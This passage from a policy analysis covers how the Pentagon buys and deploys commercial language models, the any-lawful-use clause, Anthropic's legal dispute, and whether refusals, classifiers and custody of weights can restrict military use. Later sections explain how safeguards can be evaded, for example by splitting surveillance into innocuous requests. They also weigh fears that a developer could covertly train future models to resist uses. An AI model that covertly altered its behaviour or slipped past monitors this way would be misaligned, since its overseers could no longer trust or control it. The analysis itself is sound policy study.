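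This is one person's estimate, and it concerns office work rather than Maven. Access may also have varied, because the GenAI.mil task force was training sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. But the official complained about connections and permissions, not the models' ability. Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office takes many months. Users also need time to learn each model's typical mistakes. Kahn worried that after a switch they would check for the old model's errors and miss the new one's.

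The Pentagon has also integrated AI further into targeting than into some of the work that looks most civilian. Stanley said in September that it was very good at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its logistics and supply-chain data, some of which comes from outside suppliers. Businesses use AI for much the same logistics work, which suggests that ability alone doesn't determine where the military uses it.

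### Whether agents make integration cheap

The difficulty of integrating a model into military systems may mean that people's choices at this stage still matter. An army can have an excellent model and use it badly, or connect it only to administrative systems. But the difficulty may be temporary, because AI agents can now write the software that connects a model to everything else.

Some evidence from 2026 supports the second reading. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that Palantir had built many of its prompts and workflows using Anthropic's "Claude code", apparently a reference to the company's coding agent. Maven includes a no-code tool for building functions that run on language models, and another tool that provides interactive assistants. CSIS thinks agents may also write some of Maven's underlying software, but notes that neither the government nor its contractors have explicitly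 confirmed this.

The speed of Maven's move to other models suggests the same thing. In March, one of Reuters' sources expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of the software without Claude. By September, Vincent reports, Michael said that all the Maven work had moved over "months ago". It isn't public how much of the rebuilding was done by agents, and the speed may owe more to Palantir's software design, which the company says lets it work with many models.

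Cheaper software would probably matter most to countries without a company like Palantir. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) argues that general models have already lowered the barrier for smaller states, which can license a model instead of training one. Agents could lower it further by doing some of the integration work.

Agents can't remove all of the friction, though. An agent can write a program that connects a model to a database of intercepted messages, but someone still has to give it access to the database, approve the program for a classified network and find secure computers to run it on. As programming takes less work, these steps account for more of the remaining friction. This partly supports the first reading, because people still have to choose. But the military makes most of these choices, so they give a civilian developer little protection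 against uses it dislikes.

The military can also make those choices quickly when it has a reason to. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026, according to Mazol. After the war with Iran began, the Pentagon extended Maven to more commands and to the National Guard Bureau, and by September Maven had more than 100,000 users.

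## How the Pentagon buys commercial AI models

Companies, not defense programs, built the language models now in Maven, mostly with private money and for civilian customers. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) contrasts this with other military technologies, which grew out of national security needs and federal funding. Because the Pentagon has to buy its models, the terms of sale are one of the few ways someone outside the military could limit how it uses them.

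### The steps from contract to classified network

To sell a model to the Pentagon, a company needs a contract, or a partner that has one, and a security authorisation for the cloud systems the model will run on. For classified projects, it also needs a facility clearance. The Pentagon grades the cloud systems by "Impact Level". Level 5 is the highest for sensitive unclassified data, and Levels 6 and 7 cover classified networks. Companies often make a special version of the model for government.

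These steps have no fixed order. Anthropic announced a route onto classified networks eight months before it had a prototype agreement, while OpenAI began with the agreement:

| Step | Claude | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype agreement | July 2025 | June 2025 |
| Classified networks | Announced November 2024, through Palantir | Agreement of February 2026 |
| Government version | Claude Gov, in Pentagon use from March 2025 | ChatGPT Mil, August 2026 |
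| Authorisation at Level 5 | June 2025 | By August 2026 |
| GenAI.mil, the general platform | Planned, then dropped | August 2026 |

The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov through partners' platforms for four months before its AI office signed the July agreement with Anthropic, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A contractor can bring a model into the military while the developer is still negotiating its own larger deal.

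### The July 2025 agreements

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies would develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a task of several steps. CDAO called this a "commercial-first approach" and also wanted the companies to better understand national security needs. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

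DefenseScoop reported that OpenAI's award was a "prototype other transaction agreement" covering both warfighting and office work. "Other transactions" are deals that the Pentagon can negotiate outside most ordinary procurement rules. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite those rules. They preferred agreements that they could negotiate, sign quickly and revise as the work went on, which other transactions allow. But one expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that such agreements are a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals.

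The public learned much more about the deals in September 2026, after a lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The applications ranged from logistics to intelligence and warfighting. These prototypes became the basis for the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

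The companies also agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on missions and threats, to inform how they developed and released their technology. The companies would brief the Pentagon on how well their models performed and what future models might do, comment on its AI strategy, and send engineers and policy experts to take part in crisis simulations. The Pentagon hoped this would help refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

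The companies would also forecast the risks of their own future models. The reason given in the contracts is that the companies know best what is coming. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, calls this a conflict of interest. Both points seem right, since the people who know most about an unreleased model usually also hope to sell it.

A February 27, 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract lets the company place engineers inside the military, including at the combatant commands that run US operations in each region, to help government staff install and use its system. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The released text clearly supports her claim that they work closely with the Pentagon. Her claim about what the systems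 are for is harder to judge because the government redacted many of the details, including everything under the heading "System Oversight".

### GenAI.mil

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its AI platform for unclassified work, to service members, civilian employees and contractors. The Pentagon said the platform launched with Google's Gemini for Government and free training for all staff.

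The department's use of generative AI grew quickly. James Mazol, the senior research official, said that when the second Trump administration began, roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI models that military laboratories had built. The Department of War reported in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* that GenAI.mil had more than a million users within two months. By September 2026 it had 1.7 million users out of about 3 million personnel, according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*. About 500,000 of those users seemed to use it nearly every day.

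These figures are rough. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a weekly figure, also from a senior official, that is higher than the total Mazol had just given. The figures also don't measure what people gained from the tools.

The other suppliers took longer to join the platform. xAI signed an agreement in December 2025 and OpenAI announced its own the following February, but the Pentagon launched both companies' models only on August 31, 2026. Both sides were willing, but *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Claude was also due to join until Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms.

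Most of the advertised uses of GenAI.mil are support tasks. According to the Department of War, ChatGPT Mil is for planning, policy, logistics and administration. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists tasks such as summarising guidance and drafting procurement documents. But OpenAI also describes the model's safeguards as "supporting all lawful uses", so the standard is very broad even for office work. Mazol said the Pentagon would also extend frontier models to its secret and top secret networks and its most restricted programs.

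### The any-lawful-use clause

An AI company's usage policy normally lists what customers may not do with its model. Anthropic had a special policy for the Pentagon, with fewer limits than its commercial one. By January 2026, this policy permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had to persuade Anthropic to change the policy before doing anything it prohibited.

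An any-lawful-use clause lets the Pentagon use a model for any lawful purpose, regardless of the vendor's usage policy. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon demanded one from Anthropic as a condition for putting Claude on GenAI.mil. In a memorandum on AI strategy dated January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. He also wrote that the department must use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

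There is a reasonable case for the clause. A supplier can't foresee every mission, and a commander who has to ask a company's permission in the middle of an operation may lose time or lives. Many people would also rather leave such decisions to an elected government than to a company's executives. The military must still obey the law under the clause, which removes only the extra restrictions a supplier would like to add.

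The rest of the memorandum makes the clause more important. Hegseth wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. The long wait for Grok and ChatGPT shows that the Pentagon was far from meeting that target. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the chance that a model does something its users don't intend.

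The memorandum also set up seven projects and put office work and combat in the same program. One project is GenAI.mil. Another, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

### Agreements for classified networks

The Pentagon then signed up suppliers for its classified systems:

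| Date in 2026 | Company | What is public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | xAI | Grok may run in classified systems |
| February 27 | OpenAI | Classified deployment, with company engineers to help |
| May 1 | SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Levels 6 and 7, for "lawful operational use" |

The May list in the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* includes model developers, cloud providers and a chipmaker. SpaceX is on it partly because it now includes xAI. Reflection had not publicly released a model by July. A Pentagon official said in a report carried by the Miami Herald that some of the eight companies already had active contracts, while others had only agreed to sign one. The Pentagon did not disclose how much it would pay each company. That same week, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse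 classified work, saying that harmful uses could otherwise occur without their knowledge.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, said relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic. Vincent reports that by September about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, and that Maven's users had access to ChatGPT and Grok.

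### Who decides on a weapons use

When the Pentagon buys a missile, the supplier knows it is selling a weapon, and Congress can find the missile program in the budget. A contract for a general-purpose model with an any-lawful-use clause can cover both filling out travel forms and drawing up target lists. The developer can influence how the model is used mainly before delivery, so it has to agree to the contract without knowing whether a commander will later use the model to plan strikes.

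ChatGPT's recent history shows how little separates a model's use in offices from its use in war. The Pentagon launched ChatGPT Mil for paperwork at the end of August 2026. Less than two weeks later, Michael said that Maven users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. The two installations were separate and had different security levels, but nobody had to develop a different model for each.

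People outside the military are poorly placed to step in later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in the strike on the girls' school in Iran. Anthropic had kept limits in its contract, so a supplier that gives them up would have even less basis for stepping in. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth in July that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the new contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use".

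Warren points out that no US law forbids lethal autonomous weapons in war. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can change its own directive. Military lawyers and commanders still review strikes. However, the Brennan Center for Justice finds that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians, which weakens its internal checks.

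Some suppliers' contracts may include terms beyond the general clause. One company said that its classified agreement requires human oversight in certain situations, according to Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026), and OpenAI says its contract rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Without the full contracts, it is hard to tell whether such terms add anything to what law and Pentagon policy already require. Suppliers can also still withhold new versions, which matters because the military wants each one within 30 days. But Hegseth also ordered program managers to design systems with replaceable components, which makes losing any one supplier less disruptive.

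### Military use without a military program

These purchases are strong evidence that a model's civilian origins don't prevent military use. US defense and intelligence agencies were using Claude by 2024, the year after Anthropic first released it, although the military hadn't commissioned it. These agencies would presumably be just as interested in a national AGI project under a civilian agency.

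The models' civilian origins may matter less over time. Under the 2025 agreements, the Pentagon can tell the companies what it needs while they are still developing their models. OpenAI says it does not train its public models on data from GenAI.mil, but briefings on military problems could still influence what a company works on next.

The Pentagon's purchases are weaker evidence that capability alone causes military use, because the companies chose to sell. OpenAI banned military uses of its models until early 2024, and Google dropped a similar restriction the following year. Anthropic chose to go through a long vetting process.

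The contract money does not seem to explain the choice. Each award is worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so its award could add about 0.03 per cent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. An award of $100 million a year would be at most 0.5 per cent of that.

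The awards are only part of what the industry earns from defense. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked for nine AI firms' Pentagon work in the last fiscal year, though some of the nine were included only because they own a large stake in a company with a recent award. Even if Alphabet had received all of it, the money would have been less than 2 per cent of its revenue. Companies of this size could afford to turn the Pentagon down. It is harder to judge whether the younger laboratories could, because they may value a government contract for the later business it brings.

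But a company that refuses to sell to the Pentagon keeps only its own model out of military use. The Pentagon now has several suppliers of general-purpose models, and Bowne's research suggests that many AI companies want it as a customer.

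## What a government can do when a supplier refuses

In early 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's any-lawful-use clause while its model was already running on classified networks. The dispute that followed is the best test so far of whether a supplier can sell a general-purpose model to a military and still prevent some uses of it. Anthropic was in a fairly strong position, because the Pentagon relied on a single model for its classified work and the company by then objected to only two points.

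### The ultimatum

Amodei and Michael exchanged draft contract language by email from December 2025 to early March 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions. It kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude itself would identify a target, decide that the target met the conditions for an attack, and launch the strike. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

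On February 24, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to fill orders for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

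These threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude is too dangerous to keep using and the other that the government can't do without it. They make more sense as bargaining pressure.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. By the following day, the United States was at war with Iran, and Claude was still part of Maven.

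Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services, and the housing finance regulator moved to end their use of Claude. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement.

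The negotiations continued even after Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

### Two laws about sabotage

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the government exclude a technology supplier on security grounds. Both require a written finding that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

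| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who can use it | The Secretary of Defense | The head of an agency |
| Whose acts count | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What acts count | Sabotage, malicious functions, other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, other manipulation |
| Warning to the company | The law requires none | Before exclusion, unless the need is urgent |
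| Where the company can sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |

Neither law goes as far as the February announcements. The 2010 law covers sensitive national security systems and does not let the Secretary shut a company out of other agencies or make contractors drop it entirely. The 2018 law lets an agency bar contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's own work. Anthropic sued under both on March 9, so two courts considered much the same events.

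### Judge Lin's ruling

In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the designation under the 2010 law, Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott. On August 27, she ruled that all three were unlawful retaliation for speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

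Lin found most of the evidence on motive in the government's own documents. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Michael wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the designation. In it, he described a negotiation that was "potentially manageable" until it became an unacceptable threat, partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

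Government lawyers replied that the refusal alone would have led to the same result. Judge Lin rejected this for two main reasons. First, the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years while praising Claude and clearing the company for classified work. Second, the lawyers had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, and signing the contract would not have removed that risk.

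Lin also found that the government should have heard Anthropic before punishing it, and that the company did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a risk. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She left the Pentagon free to buy AI from any supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears cases under the 2018 law, refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. Lin's injunction therefore never fully restored Claude to the Pentagon's supply chain.

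On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed.

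The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the 2018 law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading, neither word requires a bad motive, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, but it gives page numbers for its quotations from the opinion.

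Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She concluded that Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deception. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. She did not reach the free speech question because she thought the law did not authorise the exclusion.

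Congress put "maliciously" before one verb on the list but not before "manipulate", which favours the majority. But the other items on the list include sabotage, which favours Henderson, since a supplier that openly states its limits in a contract does not seem much like a saboteur. Frazier (2026) also sides with Henderson in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements describe different threats.

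Lin and the D.C. Circuit could both be right about the two statutes, because the wording differs. But they disagree directly about speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and in January Amodei published a long essay on the subject, yet the Pentagon kept negotiating and acted only when the talks failed. The majority therefore concluded that the contract dispute had caused the designation.

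The timing can't really settle whether the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism or for its refusal, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both, and the punishment came the next day. Lin's other evidence is stronger, especially Michael's memorandum, which lists Anthropic's behaviour in the press as one reason the risk had grown. But the memorandum also lists the contract terms, so the Pentagon probably had both motives.

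### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises the petition's four arguments:

- The majority's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive.
- Hegseth skipped the warning that the 2018 law requires, and justified this with one sentence about urgency.
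- The Constitution also required a warning, and Anthropic got less protection than groups the government calls foreign terrorist organisations.
- Hegseth's own words show that he was retaliating against speech.

The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can lawfully keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

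### The arguments for each side

The Pentagon's case rests on the same grounds as its any-lawful-use clause, starting with accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary of defense, but neither has much power over the chief executive of a software company. AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it argues that a company may not become embedded in military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations".

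The worry that commanders would have to ask a company's permission had some basis in the negotiations. Michael told the court that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it could leave a commander waiting for the company to answer the phone while missiles were on the way.

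The Pentagon also worried that the model could behave in ways it couldn't foresee. Its memorandum claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the government later dropped most of this argument because the company can't access a model once it is installed. The concern about future versions is stronger, because a company that deeply objects to some use has a reason to train its next model to avoid it, and testing might not catch the change. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin answered this concern by noting the government's concession that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other AI model.

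Anthropic argues that it set two limits in advance, which the Pentagon's partners had agreed to, and never asked for a say in particular operations. Amodei wrote that the company understood that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and that it had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic says it based the limits on its knowledge of how its models fail. If Claude picks the wrong target, soldiers can die too, and the company that trained the model is well placed to judge how likely that mistake is. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google.

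Both arguments allow the Pentagon to buy from another supplier. The Pentagon's argument also gives some support for excluding Claude from contractors' military products, since a model inside another company's software would carry the same restrictions. It gives almost no support for banning Claude from the Treasury, or for barring contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

### What the refusal achieved

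The Pentagon told its staff on March 5 to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 1. It narrowly missed that deadline, and officials expected to move the last tenth of the classified work by October. The military therefore still depended on Anthropic for some months after the company refused, including most of a war, but Anthropic could not use that dependence to get an agreement.

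Anthropic withheld permission for mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, but it may not have prevented either. The contracts for the replacement models allow lawful uses in general, and it isn't publicly known whether the Pentagon has used any of those models for these two purposes. The rest of Claude's work in Maven continued with other models.

The dispute also affected other suppliers. Trade associations told Lin that their members had lost contracts and had to re-engineer products containing Anthropic's technology. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a restriction in a supplier's contract can help justify excluding that supplier, so the next company has a reason to accept the Pentagon's terms without arguing.

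Yet the government did not want to do without Anthropic altogether. In April, about six weeks after Trump's order, the company announced Mythos, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. According to news reports cited in Judge Lin's ruling, NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model. The White House budget office was also preparing rules so that other agencies could use it. Lin took this as further evidence that officials did not really think Anthropic would sabotage its products. The episode also suggests that a supplier's position depends heavily on its model. ChatGPT could replace Claude in Maven, but in April officials seem to have thought Mythos was worth having despite the dispute.

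### Export controls

In June the government used export controls, a power it has whether or not it is a customer. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. A June executive order had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

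This action came from a different department under different laws, so it is not good evidence that the government used export controls to win better terms for the Pentagon. Withdrawing a model doesn't give the military access to it, either. But any company negotiating with the Pentagon now knows that another part of the government can stop it from selling its best products.

| Tool | Used or threatened | Result |
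| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying elsewhere | Used | About 90 per cent of classified work moved by September 2026 |
| Exclusion under the 2010 law | Used | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | Used | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing |
| Ban at all agencies and boycott by contractors | Used | Lin ruled both unlawful |
| Compulsion under the Defense Production Act | Threatened | No court has ruled on it in this dispute |
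| Export controls | Used | Anthropic withdrew two models for 19 days |

The government probably never needed to compel the supplier, because other companies were willing to sell. The dispute therefore supports the prediction that a state will replace a supplier that refuses and continue most of the same uses, at least while it can buy elsewhere. A state might need compulsion if every leading supplier refused, or if one company built a system far better than the rest, as a developer of AGI might. Compulsion would then be more tempting but harder to carry out, because a court can order a company to hand over a model but can't easily make reluctant researchers build a good successor.

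## Whether technical restrictions can bind a government that holds the weights

Anthropic wrote its two limits on Claude into a contract, and the Pentagon escaped them by changing suppliers. A restriction built into the technology could be harder to escape, because it doesn't depend on the buyer keeping a promise. Developers' two main tools are trained refusals, where a model is trained to decline certain requests, and classifiers, which are separate programs that check what goes into or comes out of a model and can block a forbidden use. How well either works depends on who holds the weights.

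| Custody | Who sees requests | Who can change the model | Who can stop it | What enforces a restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own servers | The developer | The developer | The developer | Refusals, classifiers, closing the account, contract |
| Government cloud, developer runs the safeguards | The government and the developer's classifiers | The developer | Either side | Refusals, classifiers, contract |
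| Fixed copy on a classified network | The government | The developer, only by supplying a new version | The government | Refusals trained in before delivery, contract |
| Weights owned by the government | The government | The government | The government | The government's own rules, courts |
| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | A licence, if someone sues |

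A developer has the most control over a model when it runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can read a suspicious request and close the account the same day. But a military won't send classified data to an ordinary commercial server. The developer has almost no control once it releases the weights openly, and Chinese military researchers have already adapted American open-weight models. The Pentagon's recent contracts mostly fall between these extremes.

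### Claude as a fixed copy

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that watch for harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Claude Gov has very little of the second layer, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything or affect the model's answers.

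Judge Lin also found that the usage policy is purely contractual. Anthropic can't enforce it technically because it can't see into or control the copy it has delivered. It also can't patch that copy as a software company would, so it has to train a new model to replace it.

These facts come mainly from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He has an interest in the case, but the government did not rebut him on this point and relied on his account of how the Pentagon tests new models. By late March, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation.

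The remaining option is training. Anthropic can train a model to decline certain requests before delivery, and the government's copy will still decline them. This works best when the request reveals its purpose, as a request for help making a nerve agent does. Anthropic's two limits are much harder to enforce this way. Mass surveillance of Americans can consist of thousands of requests to translate a call or summarise a message, each of which looks like the foreign intelligence work that Anthropic allowed. To refuse correctly, the model would need information about whose calls they were and how many others the agency was processing. Similarly, a model that labels a vehicle in a drone image may have no information about whether the label goes to an analyst or straight to a launcher.

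The D.C. Circuit gave refusals more weight because they had interrupted government work more than once. But the example the government's lawyers kept raising before Judge Lin was a refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Anthropic helped to fix. Because Anthropic cooperated, the example is little evidence of whether the government could remove a refusal against the supplier's wishes.

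### Influence through the next version

The appeals judges made a better argument when Anthropic told them it had no back door or remote "kill switch" in Claude. They answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", a phrase from the opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

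This is compatible with Judge Lin's findings, which concern the copy already delivered. Lin also considered new versions, and pointed out that many other suppliers of defense software could slip unwanted functions into an update. The Pentagon's tests of each new model offer real protection, but they will find a refusal only if the testers try the kind of request that triggers it.

A supplier can therefore use its next model to impose a new restriction only if the model is enough of an improvement for the Pentagon to accept those terms. Otherwise, the Pentagon can keep the old model or buy another supplier's. When models improve within months, an old copy loses value quickly, which helps the supplier. Having several suppliers at about the same level helps the Pentagon more, as Anthropic's experience showed.

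AFPI, the think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, calls the result operational uncertainty, which fairly describes what a working restriction would create. If a supplier can reliably stop a use it objects to, a commander can't be certain of having the model for that use, and no technical design removes that conflict.

### OpenAI's safeguards in the cloud

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work on February 27, the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines" against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

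To enforce the terms of its Pentagon contract, OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud and runs its own safeguards, including classifiers that it can update. It will not install the models on "edge devices", meaning computers in or near the equipment they serve. Its engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

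On paper, this gives OpenAI much more technical control than Anthropic had. A classifier running alongside the model could detect a pattern of forbidden requests, and OpenAI could tighten it without training a new model. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this works in practice, because the public doesn't know what the classifiers flag or who receives their alerts, and the government redacted the contract's section on oversight.

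The contract is also looser than the red lines. It lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, and it prohibits using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the main policy, Directive 3000.09, is an internal document and not a statute. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. The wording OpenAI published only partly supports this, because it gives the directive's date in a sentence about testing weapons but gives no date in the sentence about human control.

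On March 2, the two sides strengthened the surveillance terms by adding that the Pentagon shall not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it has bought. The NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The word "intentionally" leaves some room for argument, since an agency might collect Americans' messages while looking for someone else's. Rosen notes that neither OpenAI's agreement nor Anthropic's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners.

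OpenAI says it retains full discretion over its safeguards, but it has also agreed to all lawful uses. The two could conflict if a classifier blocked a request that the Pentagon's lawyers had approved. OpenAI would then have to loosen the classifier or start the kind of dispute that Anthropic lost. In an internal memo obtained by the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just won the work, so his remark is weak evidence, but OpenAI hasn't published anything that would let outsiders check his claim.

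The Pentagon seems more likely to have objected to Anthropic's prohibitions than to its technical control. Michael's memorandum against Anthropic cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", but in the same week the Pentagon accepted OpenAI as a supplier that would run and update safeguards while the system was in use. It probably tolerated that control because OpenAI had accepted the any-lawful-use clause.

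### Whether keeping a model in the cloud rules out autonomous weapons

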